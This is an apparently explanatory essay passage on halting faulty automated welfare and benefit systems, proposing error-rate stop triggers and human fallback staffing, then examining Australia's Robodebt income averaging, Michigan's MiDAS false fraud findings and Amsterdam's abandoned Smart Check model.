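| Whole margin of error above 15% | The vendor goes back to the last version that passed |
| Estimated error rate above 25% | Refusals stop, and clinicians decide requests without the software |

At 25%, the average refusal does as much harm as good. The other two figures are matters of judgment. An investigation takes little effort, so a low trigger makes sense even though it will cause some false alarms. If the true error rate stayed at 9%, a quarterly sample of 800 would show a rate above 10% about once every six quarters. Going back to an older version is more disruptive, so the trigger for doing so requires stronger evidence.

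In the example, the investigation starts after the second quarter. If it brought the error rate back to 9%, about 160 fewer patients would be wrongly refused in the third quarter. If it failed, the vendor would have to restore the older version after the fourth quarter, when the error rate, allowing for the margin of error, is between 15.3% and 20.7%.

The agency should name one official, and a deputy, who can change the threshold or halt the system the same day without the vendor's consent. It should not judge that official's performance by the system's savings. Restarting the system should be harder than stopping it, and should require a new sample showing that the fault is gone. The triggers for stopping it must concern the decisions themselves, unlike most of CMS's complaints to WISeR's vendors.

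Halting a system is practical only if people can take over its work. If the program receives 10,000 requests a quarter and a clinician can decide 40 a day, the agency needs just over four full-time clinicians. An agency without those staff may keep a bad system running to avoid a backlog. Clinicians stay in practice if they decide a small share of requests by hand all year.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

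An Australian scheme popularly known as Robodebt tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits between 2015 and 2019. It used no machine learning. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), investigated how the scheme began and why it lasted so long. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints much of the inquiry's overview, explains the scheme's calculation.

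Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income people reported with employers' annual figures from the tax office, and staff had investigated the roughly 20,000 most suspicious files each year. Under Robodebt, the department asked people to explain any discrepancy themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. If they didn't reply, or simply confirmed the annual figure, the system spread the income evenly over the period and calculated a debt.

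Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then lost the job and received benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. (All amounts in this part are in Australian dollars.) The person earned $26,000 in 13 fortnights, which averages $1,000 a fortnight over all 26. In a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit is $550 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100.

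| Each fortnight on benefits | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $550 | $100 |
| Benefit received | $550 | $550 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent debt comes to $5,850, and the scheme's 10% penalty raises it to $6,435, but the person owes nothing. The tax office's annual total was accurate, but it didn't show when the person earned the money. Exact job dates would have made the calculation right in this case, but employers only had to report the financial year. Peter Whiteford, a professor who studied the scheme for the inquiry, had warned about averaging in 2017. He recalled thinking "they can't possibly have done that" at the time, in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

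The department's own statistics hid the problem because the department judged the rule by how often the rule produced a debt. It said that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the remaining 20% an error rate. Both assumed that the debts were real, but by late January 2017, 76% of people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging. After changes in 2017 that included a manual step before averaging, about 48% of people who received a letter had no debt, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

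### Five years of warnings

The first sign of trouble came in 2014, before the scheme began, when the department compared averaged debts with manual calculations. Just over 95% of them differed, so the proxy failed a direct test. Some of the differences may have been small, and the figure doesn't show how many people owed nothing.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law | Officials took averaging out of the proposal's wording and told Cabinet that the way they assessed income wouldn't change |
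| Mid-2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot didn't respond to the department | A manager stopped the written results from going to the department's head |
| 2016 and January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers and then with the department's head | The inquiry found that the head failed to engage with them |
| March 2017 | A tribunal found that averaging didn't prove a debt | The department didn't appeal, and went on averaging |
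| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | Officials never had the advice finalized |

The promised savings explain much of the delay in stopping Robodebt. In 2015 the government expected $1.7 billion over five years from the package that contained the scheme, and later budgets raised the total for the scheme to $4.772 billion. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the inquiry concluded that the focus on savings meant "it was never an option to stop". But stopping was possible in practice, since the department running the scheme suspended income averaging from February to August 2017 for people who had received a letter but hadn't finished the review, and then resumed it.

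Outside checks also failed. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law, first withheld the 2014 legal advice and then gave a false explanation of it. The Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers cited that report as proof the scheme was sound. Tribunal members found the error, but nobody published their decisions, so the department could correct one person's debt and keep using the rule on everyone else.

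It took two court cases to end the averaging. In September 2019 the government's senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, said that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The minister announced the change on November 19, almost two months later and 32 months after the tribunal's decision.

By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men caught up in the scheme who had died by suicide. Robodebt saved an estimated $406 million but cost $971 million to run, defend and wind back, a net loss of $565 million.

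In June 2026 a judge approved a further robodebt settlement of $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government also planned a law to keep the compensation from counting as income when it calculates people's benefits.

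Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations address places where warnings failed to get through. The Commission wanted important tribunal decisions to reach senior officials, frontline staff to have a better way to report problems, and departments to document the assumptions behind savings estimates. It also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. These changes would make it harder for officials to say they didn't know. They wouldn't have been enough on their own, because several senior officials did know, and none of the recommendations sets an error rate at which a system must stop.

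### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people who claimed unemployment benefits had committed fraud. Government Technology reports that from October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS made these decisions without human backup, in cases dating back to 2007, and falsely accused about 20,000 people. A state review of some of its findings concluded that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) says this rate applies to cases the computer decided.

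The state then reviewed about 28,000 more cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). This error rate, though still high, was much lower than the rate for cases without human involvement.

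In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a three-month quarter, the same kind of mistake as in Robodebt. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaging gives her $500 in every week, so she seems to have hidden $3,500 of income. Staff who rely on the averaged figure will make the same mistake as the software. The federal labor department later disallowed the practice. Michigan reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly wages. Employers often didn't, so some of the people it cleared may have been overpaid.

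Michigan law allowed a fine of up to four times the overpayment, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 could owe $15,000, including repayment. The fines went into a state fund that helps pay for running the agency, so the agency had little financial reason to look for false findings of fraud. In August 2017 the state was refunding more than $20.8 million to people whose findings it had reversed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

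According to federal court opinions in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, three companies worked on MiDAS. Fast Enterprises supplied and configured the main system, SAS provided fraud-detection software, and CSG Government Solutions helped oversee the project. In September 2014, CSG reported that cases inherited from the old system took up 33% of the agency's workload and were harder to handle, partly because of the converted data. This early warning was about workload, but faulty records could also lead to false accusations.

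Appeals gave a clearer sign that the findings were wrong. The state auditor found in early 2016 that only 8% of appeals had upheld the finding of fraud, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Appeals can't establish an overall error rate, but losing 92% of them is reason enough to re-review a random sample immediately. In this case, the sample would have confirmed that most of the findings were wrong. The agency had also made appeals a weaker signal in 2014 by failing to notify accused people properly, so many couldn't appeal in time.

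Local reporters publicized false accusations, and in August 2015 the agency stopped making automatic findings of fraud. That protected new claimants, but people the agency had already accused had to wait for the reviews, which ended two years later. An order to halt a system should also suspend collection based on its past decisions until someone has checked them.

The state agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017, according to Bridge Michigan, and later awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. That October, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*.

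### A model that Amsterdam dropped

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, a machine-learning model that picked out welfare applications for investigation, before it went into regular use. The city hoped it would treat applicants more fairly than caseworkers did and lead to fewer needless investigations. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw followed the project and published their account in 2025.

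An early version of the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications for three months. It flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. It was also now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The city ended the project later that year.

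Smart Check was technically far more complicated than Robodebt, yet its faults led to a decision within months. Both systems had discouraging pilot results. In Australia a manager kept the written results from the head of the department, while in Amsterdam they reached the politicians who could end the project. Amsterdam also measured what it wanted to achieve, by checking whether the model found the right applications and whom it wrongly flagged, whereas the department behind Robodebt counted debts.

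Stopping was also easier for Amsterdam because the city had not built billions in expected savings into its budget and its caseworkers could still do the job. Returning to caseworkers doesn't guarantee fair decisions, since they also make mistakes and have biases. The city can check by sampling their decisions and testing them as it tested the model's.
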